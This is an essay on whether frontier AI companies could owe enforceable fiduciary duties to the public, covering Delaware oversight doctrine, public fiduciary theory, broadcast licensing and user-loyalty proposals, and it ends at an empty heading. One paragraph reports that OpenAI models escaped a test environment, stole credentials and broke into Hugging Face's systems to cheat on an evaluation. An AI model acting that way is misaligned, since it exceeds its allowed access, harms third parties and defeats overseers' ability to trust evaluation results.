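# Enforceable public fiduciary duties for AI companies

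## What do AI company directors owe, and to whom?

A proposed public fiduciary duty would legally require frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, to use the power that comes with building advanced AI for the public's benefit. Someone other than the companies' investors could enforce the duty in court. Several of these companies say they exist to benefit humanity, and OpenAI's charter states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that such a broad duty could bind anyone.

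The proposal has no settled text, and its advocates differ over whether the company or its directors would owe the duty, what it would require, who could sue and how outsiders would check the facts. Company law already has an established doctrine of fiduciary duty, but it focuses on investors' interests, and most of the argument is about how far it can be extended. In the United States, each state writes its own company law and a company chooses the state where it incorporates. Delaware matters most because so many large companies choose it. Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite* cites figures showing that about 68 percent of the Fortune 500 were incorporated there in 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic are too.

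### Loyalty, care and good faith

A fiduciary is a person whom the law obliges to use entrusted power for someone else's benefit or for a set purpose. Trustees, lawyers, guardians and company directors are all fiduciaries. The best-known American statement of the idea comes from Meinhard v. Salmon, a 1928 New York case. Meinhard and Salmon had pooled their money to lease and develop a property, and as the lease ran out, Salmon accepted a bigger deal from the landlord without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon should have disclosed the offer and had to share the new deal. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that such a relationship demands "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", a much stricter standard than ordinary commercial honesty.

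Directors owe two fiduciary duties, loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the interests of the corporation and its stockholders above one's own. For example, a director who secretly owns part of a chip supplier may not steer the company's orders to it. Care means that before making a decision, directors must inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them", in the words of a Delaware judgment that Mojica quotes. Delaware's courts now treat good faith, which is harder to define, as part of loyalty. Directors act in bad faith if they intend to do something other than advance the company's interests, intend to break the law, or consciously ignore a known duty to act. Even serious carelessness does not count as bad faith, and most of the cases below depend on that distinction.

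Directors owe their fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. According to Mojica, this is because stockholders hand their property to managers whose skill they depend on, and the managers accept the role. A stranger injured by an AI model has not entrusted anything to the directors. That stranger may have a claim against the company for negligence or a defective product, and a regulator may fine the company, but neither can sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Directors of an ordinary corporation may consider customers, neighbors or the public when doing so serves stockholders in the long run, but they owe those people no fiduciary duties. The usual defense of this rule is that a director who must answer to everyone can excuse almost any decision by pointing to someone it helped.

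Harm to outsiders therefore shows up in company law only at second hand, when it costs the corporation money.

### From a bad decision to a liable director

Suppose the board of an AI company approves the release of a model even though its engineers asked for two more months of testing. The model causes serious harm, the company pays out billions, and a stockholder wants the directors to cover the loss.

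The stockholder must first overcome the business judgment rule, under which courts decline to second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. In a passage Mojica quotes, a Delaware court in 1924 presumed that directors act from "a bona fide regard for the interests of the corporation". The stockholder has to rebut that presumption with facts. If the directors read the engineers' request, discussed it and concluded that a rival's launch made waiting too expensive, the suit will probably fail, because the court will not consider whether they were right. A Delaware statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on company officers or on experts chosen with reasonable care. The rationale is that companies make money by taking risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take too few.

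If the directors never looked at the request, that might amount to gross negligence, which Delaware courts require to find a breach of the duty of care. But the company's charter very likely contains a clause that excuses directors from paying damages for such breaches. Delaware's legislature authorized these clauses in 1986, a year after the state's Supreme Court held a board personally liable for selling its company in haste. The clauses do not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law, so in practice a stockholder seeking damages from directors has to show something worse than carelessness.

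Because the corporation lost the money, the claim belongs to the corporation, and its board ordinarily decides whether to sue. A stockholder can get around the board only by a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. Before filing one, the stockholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Under a 2021 Delaware Supreme Court test, asking is futile if at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, gained personally from the wrong, or lack independence from someone who faces such liability or gained from the wrong. The stockholder must plead this in detail before they can demand documents and testimony in the lawsuit. Stockholders get that detail mainly by using a separate right to inspect company records, which Delaware's legislature narrowed in 2025.

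If the stockholder wins, the damages go to the company. The people the model hurt get nothing from the suit, and only those who owned stock could have brought it.

### Where public rules get in

Two doctrines bring rules made to protect the public into this otherwise private arrangement. One is the oversight duty, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems and respond to warnings. Lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that federal prosecutors accused of paying doctors for patient referrals. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to supervise employees. The case, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), went to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases. Allen, who headed the court, only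 had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, and saw "a very low probability" that the directors had breached any duty. They had taken legal advice, commissioned outside audits and issued an ethics manual with a hotline. The settlement created a new compliance committee and required no payment from the directors.

The opinion is famous for Allen's reasoning that directors must try to ensure that information about the company's compliance with law reaches the board, and that a sustained or systematic failure to try can make them liable. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the standard in 2006 and placed it under the duty of loyalty, so the charter clauses that excuse careless directors do not cover it. A stockholder can now bring a claim by showing either that the board made no effort to set up a reporting system or that it had one and consciously ignored the red flags it raised. Allen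 himself called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", a line quoted in *Duty of Oversight* (2026), from the practitioners' site TheCorporateCounsel.net.

That was a fair description for two decades, until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The opinion recounts that a listeria outbreak in 2015 forced the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries to recall every product, stop production at all its plants and lay off more than a third of its workforce. Three consumers died, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). A lower court dismissed the stockholder's suit because management had reported to the board on the company's operations in general. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, although Blue Bell had food safety programs and "nominally complied with FDA regulations", a phrase quoted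 in Jackson Walker's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Directors' Fiduciary Duties Require Monitoring Mission-Critical Risks*. The justices saw no effort by the board itself to oversee food safety. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* explains the core of the holding, which is that a company with a single product can survive only if customers trust that product to be safe, and this board had no committee charged with food safety.

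Marchand understandably appeals to people who worry about AI. Like the company in that case, a frontier developer depends on one kind of product, and that product can hurt people. But the plaintiff was a stockholder, and the deaths mattered to the suit because they had severely damaged the business.

The other doctrine forbids directors to break the law knowingly, even for the stockholders' profit. Robert Rhee, writing on Columbia Law School's blog in October 2026, lists it among four forms of corporate bad faith and names it after Massey Energy, a coal company. Stockholders sued Massey's directors after an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, and the Delaware judge in that case wrote that the state's law "does not charter law breakers". The business judgment rule does not protect a decision to break the law, so a board may not choose to do so because the fines would cost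 less than compliance.

Both doctrines apply only where there is a law to break. LexBlog reports that a stockholder sued the directors of B. Riley, a financial firm, citing falling projections, debt downgrades and doubtful collateral. The court said these were signs of bad business, not illegality, so ignoring them could not breach the oversight duty. Similarly, an AI company's board may not breach that duty if it ignores reports of a dangerous capability that no statute addresses.

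A ruling of August 2026 shows how little the duty demands of a board that pays attention. After a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft in January 2024, stockholders alleged that the directors had ignored safety warnings and set production targets that the factories could not safely meet. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the plaintiffs lost because their own documents showed the board receiving detailed safety reports and management acting on them. The court accepted Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Nelles and colleagues belong to the firm that defended Boeing and naturally stress the breadth of the win, but the court's reasoning follows from the bad-faith standard, because directors who receive reports and respond to them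 have tried to do their duty, whether or not the aircraft is safe.

Some oversight claims survive motions to dismiss. An earlier suit over Boeing's safety oversight ended in 2021 in one of the largest derivative settlements on record. In September 2025 a court let oversight claims proceed in a case about Teligent, a drug maker. Jenner & Block notes that the chief executive and the chief scientific officer had to answer for allegedly keeping regulatory problems from the board, while the claim for mere lack of care failed. Meta's stockholders took an $8 billion oversight claim to trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, though testimony about the company's reporting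 system had surprised the court. The court appears not to have issued a judgment by early December.

### The oversight duty and AI

As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). That leaves arguments by analogy, and the boldest is in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation to a Hamburg conference in July. It starts from a March 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. The presentation argues that once juries return verdicts like that, a board can no longer treat the safety of its product as ordinary business risk, because safety has become critical to the company's mission and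 Marchand therefore obliges the board to monitor it.

That seems right, and a frontier company's directors would be vulnerable after Marchand if they had no regular channel for news about model safety. But the same presentation concedes that oversight "requires attention without specifying conclusions", and even poor attention can suffice. Mojica imagines a board that relies on an automated system that catches only 40 percent of illegal payments, and suspects that the directors would escape liability because they had a system. WilmerHale's *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026) adds that internal monitoring and diagnosis after an incident are both harder when nobody can explain why a model behaved as it did. That would presumably also make it harder for a stockholder to plead what the directors knew.

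Stockholders have begun to sue anyway. On November 11, 2026, Phil Rosen, a stockholder of Google's parent Alphabet, filed a derivative suit in a federal court in California against 13 directors and officers, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that they let Google train its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors that the work was responsible. Rosen calls this an unlawful business strategy. The suit also accuses the board of ignoring red flags that led to a "tidal wave of litigation", according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The complaint thus draws on both doctrines, neglected warnings and knowing illegality.

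Rosen wants damages, the return of executives' pay and court-ordered changes to how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. Any money would go to Alphabet. Part of the alleged loss comes from share buybacks and is unrelated to authors or musicians. Alphabet spent $169.6 billion buying back its own shares, at prices Rosen says were too high because investors did not know of the legal risk. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) adds that, by Rosen's figures, the directors and officers together hold 54.3 percent of the votes, so outside stockholders cannot simply replace the board. No court has tested the allegations, and Alphabet had not responded by late November. A claim of knowing illegality also requires proof that the conduct was illegal, and American courts have yet to settle when training on copyrighted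 work infringes.

Other stockholders have also sued directors. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability insurance, covers a June 30 suit against 14 Microsoft directors and officers and mentions a similar one against Adobe's board in April. A *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) of August 14 accuses Apple's leaders of an "ask forgiveness not approval" approach to training data, a phrase that also appears in Rosen's complaint. The D&O Diary calls such cases follow-on suits, in which outsiders sue the company over an injury and a stockholder then sues the directors over the company's cost of being sued. All of these suits concern property and privacy rights that legislatures enacted long ago. None concerns whether a model was too dangerous to release, and a stockholder would have much less law to cite on that question.

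### Five companies and their forms

How much of this applies to a given developer depends partly on its legal form. Alphabet, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are ordinary corporations, whose directors owe the duties described above. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. xAI was also a public benefit corporation, in Nevada, for about a year, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*. It has been part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

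| Company | Legal form, late 2026 | Stated mission |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, parent of Google DeepMind | Ordinary corporation, publicly traded | Google: to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful. Google DeepMind: to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity |
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
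| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation; its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some directors | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation, publicly traded | To build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible |
| xAI/SpaceX | Ordinary corporation | xAI: to understand the universe. SpaceX: to make humanity multiplanetary |

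## Can a company owe a fiduciary duty to the public?

The missions in that table concern people far beyond each company's investors, but directors owe those people no fiduciary duties under existing law. Advocates of a public duty argue from two premises. The first is that courts impose fiduciary duties on people who hold discretionary power over others who cannot protect themselves by contract. The second is that frontier AI companies hold that kind of power over the public. Advocates conclude that the companies should owe the public a fiduciary duty.

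### From power to duty

Most accounts of fiduciary law contain something like the first premise. In *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), Leib and Galoob list discretion, trust and vulnerability as the general signs of a fiduciary relationship. They also quote the Canadian case Frame v. Smith (1987), in which Justice Bertha Wilson described a fiduciary as someone who can unilaterally use a power to affect the legal or practical interests of another person, who is "at the mercy of" the fiduciary. Law and economics scholars start from contracts instead, as Benthall and Shekman explain in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A patient cannot write a contract that covers every choice a surgeon might face, or easily check afterwards whether the surgeon chose well, so courts fill the gap with general duties of loyalty and care.

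*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), recounts an incident that illustrates the second premise. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face's customers had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and no practical way to bargain for one.

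But drivers fit the same description, since pedestrians are at their mercy and cannot bargain with them. Courts respond with a duty of care under negligence law, but nobody expects drivers to put pedestrians' interests ahead of their own. In *The Public Trust*, Endicott (2018) uses road traffic to show that strangers can depend on one another's good conduct without being fiduciaries. On Endicott's account, a fiduciary, unlike a driver, must use a power exclusively for the good of particular people.

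A fiduciary also acts for somebody. *Fiduciary Governance* (Miller and Gold, 2015) describes fiduciary authority as the standing to make legal decisions on another's behalf, as when a trustee invests a family's money or a guardian consents to a child's surgery. OpenAI can hurt a stranger, but it cannot sign a contract in the stranger's name. "Power" means authority in the first premise and influence in the second, so the conclusion does not follow. *Leaders Are Not Fiduciaries* (Williams, 2020) argues against a similar inference about leaders, whom people have long called fiduciaries because their decisions affect so many lives.

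In a 2011 case about nursing-home fees in Alberta, Canada's Supreme Court held that vulnerability alone does not create a fiduciary duty. The fiduciary must also have undertaken to act in the best interests of a defined person or class. An AI company could give such an undertaking, and OpenAI's charter comes close by stating a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but humanity is hardly a defined class. Bray and Miller add in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (2020) that courts do not infer a fiduciary relationship from language of good faith, because people use such language in all kinds of dealings.

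The argument therefore works better as advice to legislatures than as a description of duties that courts could recognize now. Legislatures do create fiduciaries by statute, as Congress did in 1974 for people who manage workers' pension plans. An advocate still has to explain why an AI company should owe strangers loyalty when negligence law already requires it to take care not to harm them. The best answer is probably the conflict of interest. A company that owes only a duty of care may count its own lost sales as a cost of delaying a release, while a duty of loyalty would forbid it to let its own gain decide whether to delay.

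### Public officials as fiduciaries

Some legal scholars argue that public officials are fiduciaries because governments, too, hold power over people who never agreed to it. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, hold that a state acts legitimately only if its action can be interpreted as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. Their premise is that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control, so whoever holds power must give due regard to the interests of those under it and be ready to explain how each decision serves them. Criddle had already applied fiduciary duties to government agencies in *Fiduciary Foundations of Administrative Law* (2006). Leib, Ponet and Serota (2013) extended them to judges in *A Fiduciary Theory of Judging*, which includes advice on matters such as campaign contributions in judicial elections.

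Fiduciary theory appeals to its supporters partly because it does not depend on consent. Philosophers have struggled for centuries to show that citizens agreed to be governed, and Leib and Galoob see the theory's focus on how officials use power as an advantage. The same reasoning might extend to a private company whose products affect people who never chose them.

Supporters disagree about whether a fiduciary's motives matter. Leib and Galoob think a fiduciary must act for the right reasons as well as in the right way. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that private law ignores motive so long as fiduciaries do their job with due regard for their beneficiaries, even if they act out of fear of punishment or hope of heaven. Suppose an AI company's board delays a dangerous model only because it fears bad publicity. The board has done its duty under Criddle and Fox-Decent's view but not under Leib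 and Galoob's, which would require a plaintiff to produce evidence of what the directors were thinking.

The sharpest critics, Bray and Miller, argue that the whole tradition rests on a metaphor. Plato's rulers were "guardians" in the sense of sentries, without the legal duties of guardianship. Cicero only compared governing to the office of a trustee. Locke did speak of fiduciary power, but he left it to the people, rather than a court, to remedy a breach by removing their rulers. Bray and Miller also point out that lawyers in 1789 had separate rules for trustees, agents and others, but no general "fiduciary law" for the Constitution's drafters to borrow. Courts recognized fiduciaries by category, so anyone who claims that presidents are fiduciaries has to produce a statute or a line of cases that made them so.

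Critics are also suspicious of how easily the theory can be used for opposing political aims. Some writers used it against Barack Obama's health-care law, and others later used it against self-dealing by Donald Trump. *Fiduciary Creep* (2020), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, notes this shift from right to left and a similar turn to fiduciary ideas in internet law.

This criticism is decisive against the claim that AI companies already owe the public a fiduciary duty. It is much weaker against a proposal for a new statute, because Bray and Miller are arguing about what the Constitution already requires. But one of their points also applies to a statute. They quote Paul Finn, an Australian judge who helped found the field, as doubting that the idea of the state as trustee would give courts "workable criteria" for reviewing official decisions, and a duty to benefit humanity has the same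 weakness. Finn, however, could rely on elections to discipline officials. Only stockholders, or whoever else the company's charter empowers, vote for an AI company's board, so the public has more need of a court.

### Conflicting interests and missing claimants

The legal scholar Seth Davis, whom Leib and Galoob quote, objects to public fiduciary theory because members of the public want different things. Trustees serve "a discrete class of beneficiaries" with interests that others can observe, and Davis finds no real equivalent in public law. If a company built a model that was unusually good at biology, for example, patients with rare diseases would want it released soon, people who worry about engineered viruses would want the company to wait, and some laboratory workers would rather the model did not exist.

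One reply is that the company could owe the public a duty of even-handedness. Trustees often serve beneficiaries who disagree, such as a widow who wants income now and children who want the fund to grow. Benthall and Shekman explain that the duty of impartiality forbids a trustee to let favoritism or self-interest influence how they balance these interests, but does not require them to treat all beneficiaries equally. Such a rule can have force in flagrant cases. The Independence Institute's *The Constitution was adopted amid a belief that government is a public trust* describes an argument that racial segregation in Washington's schools breached a fiduciary duty not to treat people differently without reasonable cause. But the choice between the patients and the people afraid of viruses is a policy judgment, and a board that made it honestly would satisfy the duty whichever way it decided.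 The duty would prohibit little more than decisions like releasing the model early to raise the company's share price.

Miller and Gold give a better reply by arguing that a fiduciary can serve a purpose instead of persons. Their main example is the charitable trust. The trustees of a fund for family literacy owe loyalty to that goal, and no particular family can demand a share. Such trusts last for centuries while the people they help come and go. A court can substitute a new purpose when the old one becomes impossible, as happened with the care of horses that pulled fire wagons. Although Miller rejects a fiduciary Constitution in his work with Bray, his theory with Gold best fits a public duty for companies.

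A purpose settles some of the conflict among members of the public in advance. The trustees of a literacy fund, for example, don't have to weigh literacy against fighting malaria. But Miller and Gold say a purpose has to be "tolerably clear", and "benefit all of humanity" gives almost no guidance on the biology model. A workable duty would need a narrower purpose.

Endicott accepts that public bodies must serve the public good but denies that this makes them fiduciaries. A public museum's employees must set aside their private interests, but the museum itself has none to set aside because its interest is the public's. That seems right about museums, but it is a weaker objection to a duty on AI companies, which have investors and interests of their own to set aside.

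Critics also say that a duty to everyone is a duty to no one, because no particular person can complain when a company breaks it. Charity law is again a counterexample. Miller and Gold describe trustees' obligations as "standalone duties", which bind the trustees although no individual has a matching right to performance. Someone else, usually a state attorney general, enforces them. A public duty on AI companies could work the same way, but only if the statute named an enforcer.

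### The broadcaster as public trustee

The closest American precedent is the licensing of radio and television stations. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses stations because only a limited number can broadcast without interfering with one another. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a station must serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and for most of the twentieth century stations received their frequencies for free.

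For decades the FCC let hardly anyone challenge a broadcast license except rivals who would lose money or suffer interference. That changed because of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. About 45 percent of the people in its main viewing area were Black, and viewers complained that it kept supporters of civil rights off the air. It had once cut off a network program featuring the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and put up a sign blaming cable trouble. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and local residents asked the FCC not to renew the license. The agency replied that they lacked standing (the right to bring a particular claim) and that it could represent the public itself. It renewed the license for a year.

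A federal appeals court reversed that decision in Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC (1966). Judge Warren Burger called a broadcast license "a public trust subject to termination for breach of duty" and found that experience had disproved the FCC's claim to be an adequate guardian of viewers' interests. To address the fear that millions of viewers would turn up at every hearing, he let the agency choose which community representatives could take part and how many. The FCC then held its hearing and renewed the license again. The court threw out that renewal in 1969, and a nonprofit group took over the station in 1971.

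The Supreme Court applied the word "fiduciary" to broadcasters in another 1969 case, Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC. A Pennsylvania station had aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook free time to reply. The station argued that the order violated its freedom of speech, but the Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Byron White wrote that the government may require a licensee "to conduct himself as a proxy or fiduciary" for the community, because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one.

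Red Lion shows that American law can treat a private, profit-making company as a fiduciary for the public. The Court held that the government may impose such a duty, not that the duty arises by itself. Detailed FCC rules required the station to notify the person attacked, supply a tape or transcript, and offer time to respond. Viewers could not sue a station for damages for breaching its trust. They could ask the FCC to act and then ask a court to review the agency's response, but the main threat to a station was losing its license.

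The agency eventually lost interest in making that threat. In 1982 FCC chairman Mark Fowler co-wrote an article proposing to treat broadcasters as "marketplace participants" instead of community trustees. The FCC dropped many programming requirements for radio in 1981 and for television in 1984. In 1987 it abandoned the fairness doctrine, which had required stations to cover controversial issues and air opposing views. President Ronald Reagan vetoed a bill that year that would have written the doctrine into statute. The personal-attack rule from Red Lion survived until 2000, when an appeals court ordered the FCC to repeal it. Congress and the agency also lengthened licenses from three years to eight, so stations come up for renewal much less often. The Supreme Court has never overruled Red Lion, but the duty faded because it depended on officials who stopped believing in it.

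Officials can also enforce a vague duty too zealously. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, invoked stations' public-interest obligations while threatening action over remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. An enforcer with similarly open-ended power over AI companies could punish a company for its model's political answers and claim to be acting on humanity's behalf.

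The analogy to broadcasters is also weak because AI companies need no federal license to train a model, so the government has no license to revoke, and they do not use a scarce public resource that would justify special duties. In 1974 the Supreme Court refused to let Florida impose a right of reply on newspapers, which need no license either. An AI company would surely cite that case against any public duty that affected its models' output.

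### Loyalty to users

American law shields websites from much of the liability for what their users post. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) calls this immunity a valuable subsidy and proposes that technology companies accept fiduciary duties in return, much as broadcast stations once did for their frequencies. But companies would owe these duties mainly to their users and the people whose data they collect, and a company can be loyal to its users while harming everyone else.

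Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea of the "information fiduciary" in the 2010s. People depend on companies such as Google and Facebook, which know a lot about them and can use that knowledge against them. Balkin proposed that such companies owe duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do, and that anyone who later receives the data be required to accept the same duties.

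Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their best-known objection is that directors would owe conflicting duties to stockholders and users. The directors of a Delaware company already owe loyalty to its stockholders, and a company funded by targeted advertising makes money by watching its users closely and holding their attention as long as possible. The new duty changes little if the stockholders' interests prevail, but if the users' interests prevail, the company may have to give up the business that made it valuable. Khan and Pozen thought Balkin had not adequately addressed that possibility. They also feared that talk of loyalty would distract lawmakers from the companies' market power.

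Balkin answers that the model is "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders, and also that it would transform existing business models. These claims can both be true because directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute obliges the *company* to be loyal to users, directors must comply, as they would with a pollution limit, even when it is expensive, and stockholders have no legal complaint. Khan and Pozen have a stronger argument about incentives, since the board would still answer to investors who wanted it to do as little for users as it could get away with.

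The same reasoning applies to a public duty. If the company owes the duty, its directors face one more legal constraint of a kind they already face. But if the directors themselves owe loyalty to both the public and the stockholders, a statute would have to specify whose interests prevail when the two conflict.

Balkin's proposal never took hold in American law, although it influenced several bills in Congress and the states. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks attributes this to the fact that social media users do not delegate a defined task to the platform or trust it as they would an adviser. AI systems are different, Marks argues, because companies market them as advisers, therapists and companions, and people rely on them accordingly. Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how users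 actually rely on it. If the relationship qualifies as fiduciary, the company that deploys the system would owe users loyalty, care and confidentiality, and could not avoid these duties through its terms of service.

The Stanford brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues concentrates on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or buying goods. It would give developers and deployers four obligations:

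- to disclose business ties that could influence the agent's choices;
- not to steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- to use the data an agent gathers only for the user's task, unless the user consents to more;
- to get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

An agent that booked an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones would violate the second. The brief acknowledges that companies would owe duties to both users and shareholders, but argues that this conflict is manageable because companies in health care and finance already face it. It also argues that private lawsuits alone would probably not be enough to enforce the duties, since users rarely notice a breach and lose little money from each one.

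The two proposals differ on who should impose the duty. Marks thinks courts can begin now, using the methods they have always used for new kinds of relationship. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to legislate. They think courts are unlikely to impose the duty because agency law requires the person represented to exercise direct control over the agent. Both proposed duties are much narrower than a duty to the public. Genasci Smith and colleagues' version applies only within the task a user has delegated, and Marks rejects even a general duty from a corporation "to its users at large".

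Suppose a broker asks an AI agent to look for security flaws in a program that many hospitals use for patient records, and the agent finds a serious one. Brokers can often sell such discoveries lawfully, and a buyer who wants to break into computers will pay more if nobody else knows about the flaw. A loyal agent would keep it secret and look for the best price. The agent's developer takes no commission, uses the data for nothing else and gets the broker's approval before the sale, so it meets all four Stanford obligations. Marks's duty of confidentiality would also favor silence. The hospitals keep using the program, and their patients, who are not the agent's users, bear the risk. A duty to the public would require promptly warning the program's maker.

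Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would let a fiduciary chatbot refuse illegal or highly unethical requests, and suggests asking whether a harm affects only the user or other people too. That is sensible, but Erickson doesn't say how to weigh the answer, and the broker's request may well be legal. Older professions have had to settle such conflicts with explicit rules. Doctors, for instance, must keep their patients' secrets but must report certain infectious diseases to the health authorities. A legislature that imposed both duties on AI companies would need a similar rule. Otherwise, the developer in this example would breach one of the duties whether it spoke or kept quiet.

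## What would a public duty on AI companies say?

A legislature drafting a public duty would have to decide which companies it covers, who owes it, what it requires, whether the public's interest ranks above profit, who enforces it, and what happens after a breach. The closest existing proposals are not called "fiduciary duties", and they differ widely on these points.

Much of the case for new duties starts from how powerful AI companies have become. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that AI developers have begun to rival states in political, economic and technical power. It credits Ian Bremmer and Vili Lehdonvirta with the idea that technology companies hold "quasi-sovereign power". The paper examines how states and AI companies strengthen or weaken each other, and does not propose a fiduciary duty. The European Union, for example, weakens the companies by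 threatening large platforms with fines of up to 6 percent of annual turnover. The second Trump administration strengthened them by repealing an executive order on AI safety and backing Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure. A government that treats AI companies as national champions may not want to enforce a public duty on them.

### Conditions on the corporate form

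Susan Watson, a law professor at the University of Auckland, offers a reason why power should bring obligations. In *Reining in Big Tech Corporations* (2026), Watson argues that a corporation is an artificial person that the state creates and empowers, not just a private arrangement among investors. Incorporation lets a business outlast its founders and gives it capital that investors cannot withdraw and their personal creditors cannot seize. Watson's main historical example is the English East India Company, which received permanent capital in 1657, made laws in the territories where it held trading monopolies, and later collected taxes in India.

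If states grant these privileges, they can attach conditions to them. A summary of Watson's paper describes these conditions as "public-law-style governance obligations". The University of Auckland's *New approach needed to rein in Big Tech* (2026) lists possible conditions, including licenses for major platforms and a share in governance for the people those platforms affect. Watson's model for shared governance is New Zealand's Whanganui River, a legal person that several groups help govern.

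This argument partly repairs the analogy with broadcasters. AI companies don't need a license to train a model, but they do need a corporate charter, which a government could threaten to revoke. Since every corporation has a charter, though, Watson's theory explains only why the state may impose conditions on corporations in general. A legislature would need another reason to single out AI developers, and would still have to decide what to require of them.

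Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) uses charters in this way. The bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate that December, would require any corporation or limited liability company with more than $1 billion in annual gross receipts to get a federal charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. A company that failed to get one would stop counting as a corporation under federal law. Each chartered company would have to pursue a "general public benefit", meaning a material positive impact on society from its business as a whole. Directors would have to balance stockholders' financial interests with the best interests of everyone the company materially affects, and employees would elect at least two-fifths of the board. Warren's office describes the directors' duty as derived from the benefit corporation.

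The bill would impose a public duty on nearly every large company in America, but hardly anyone could enforce it. Under the bill, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only the company or an investor could sue, and the investor would generally need at least 2 percent of a class of shares. The company would owe no damages for failing to create a public benefit, and neither would its directors unless its charter said otherwise. The bill also includes a version of the business judgment rule, so a director who met its conditions would automatically satisfy the duty.

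The bill does let a state attorney general ask the federal office to revoke a company's charter, but this penalty has little to do with the directors' duty. The office would consider whether the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and whether it had failed to address the causes. An AI company that broke no law by releasing a dangerous model would probably keep its charter, however badly its directors had balanced the public's interests. Revocation is also so drastic that officials might rarely use it, just as they have rarely revoked broadcast licenses. Congress adjourned without passing the bill a few weeks after Warren introduced it.

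Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the public influence over AI companies as an investor, rather than a right to hold their directors to a duty. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill under which a public fund would hold shares in AI companies. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders said the board members could try to stop corporate decisions that would cause widespread job losses.

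### New boards and committees

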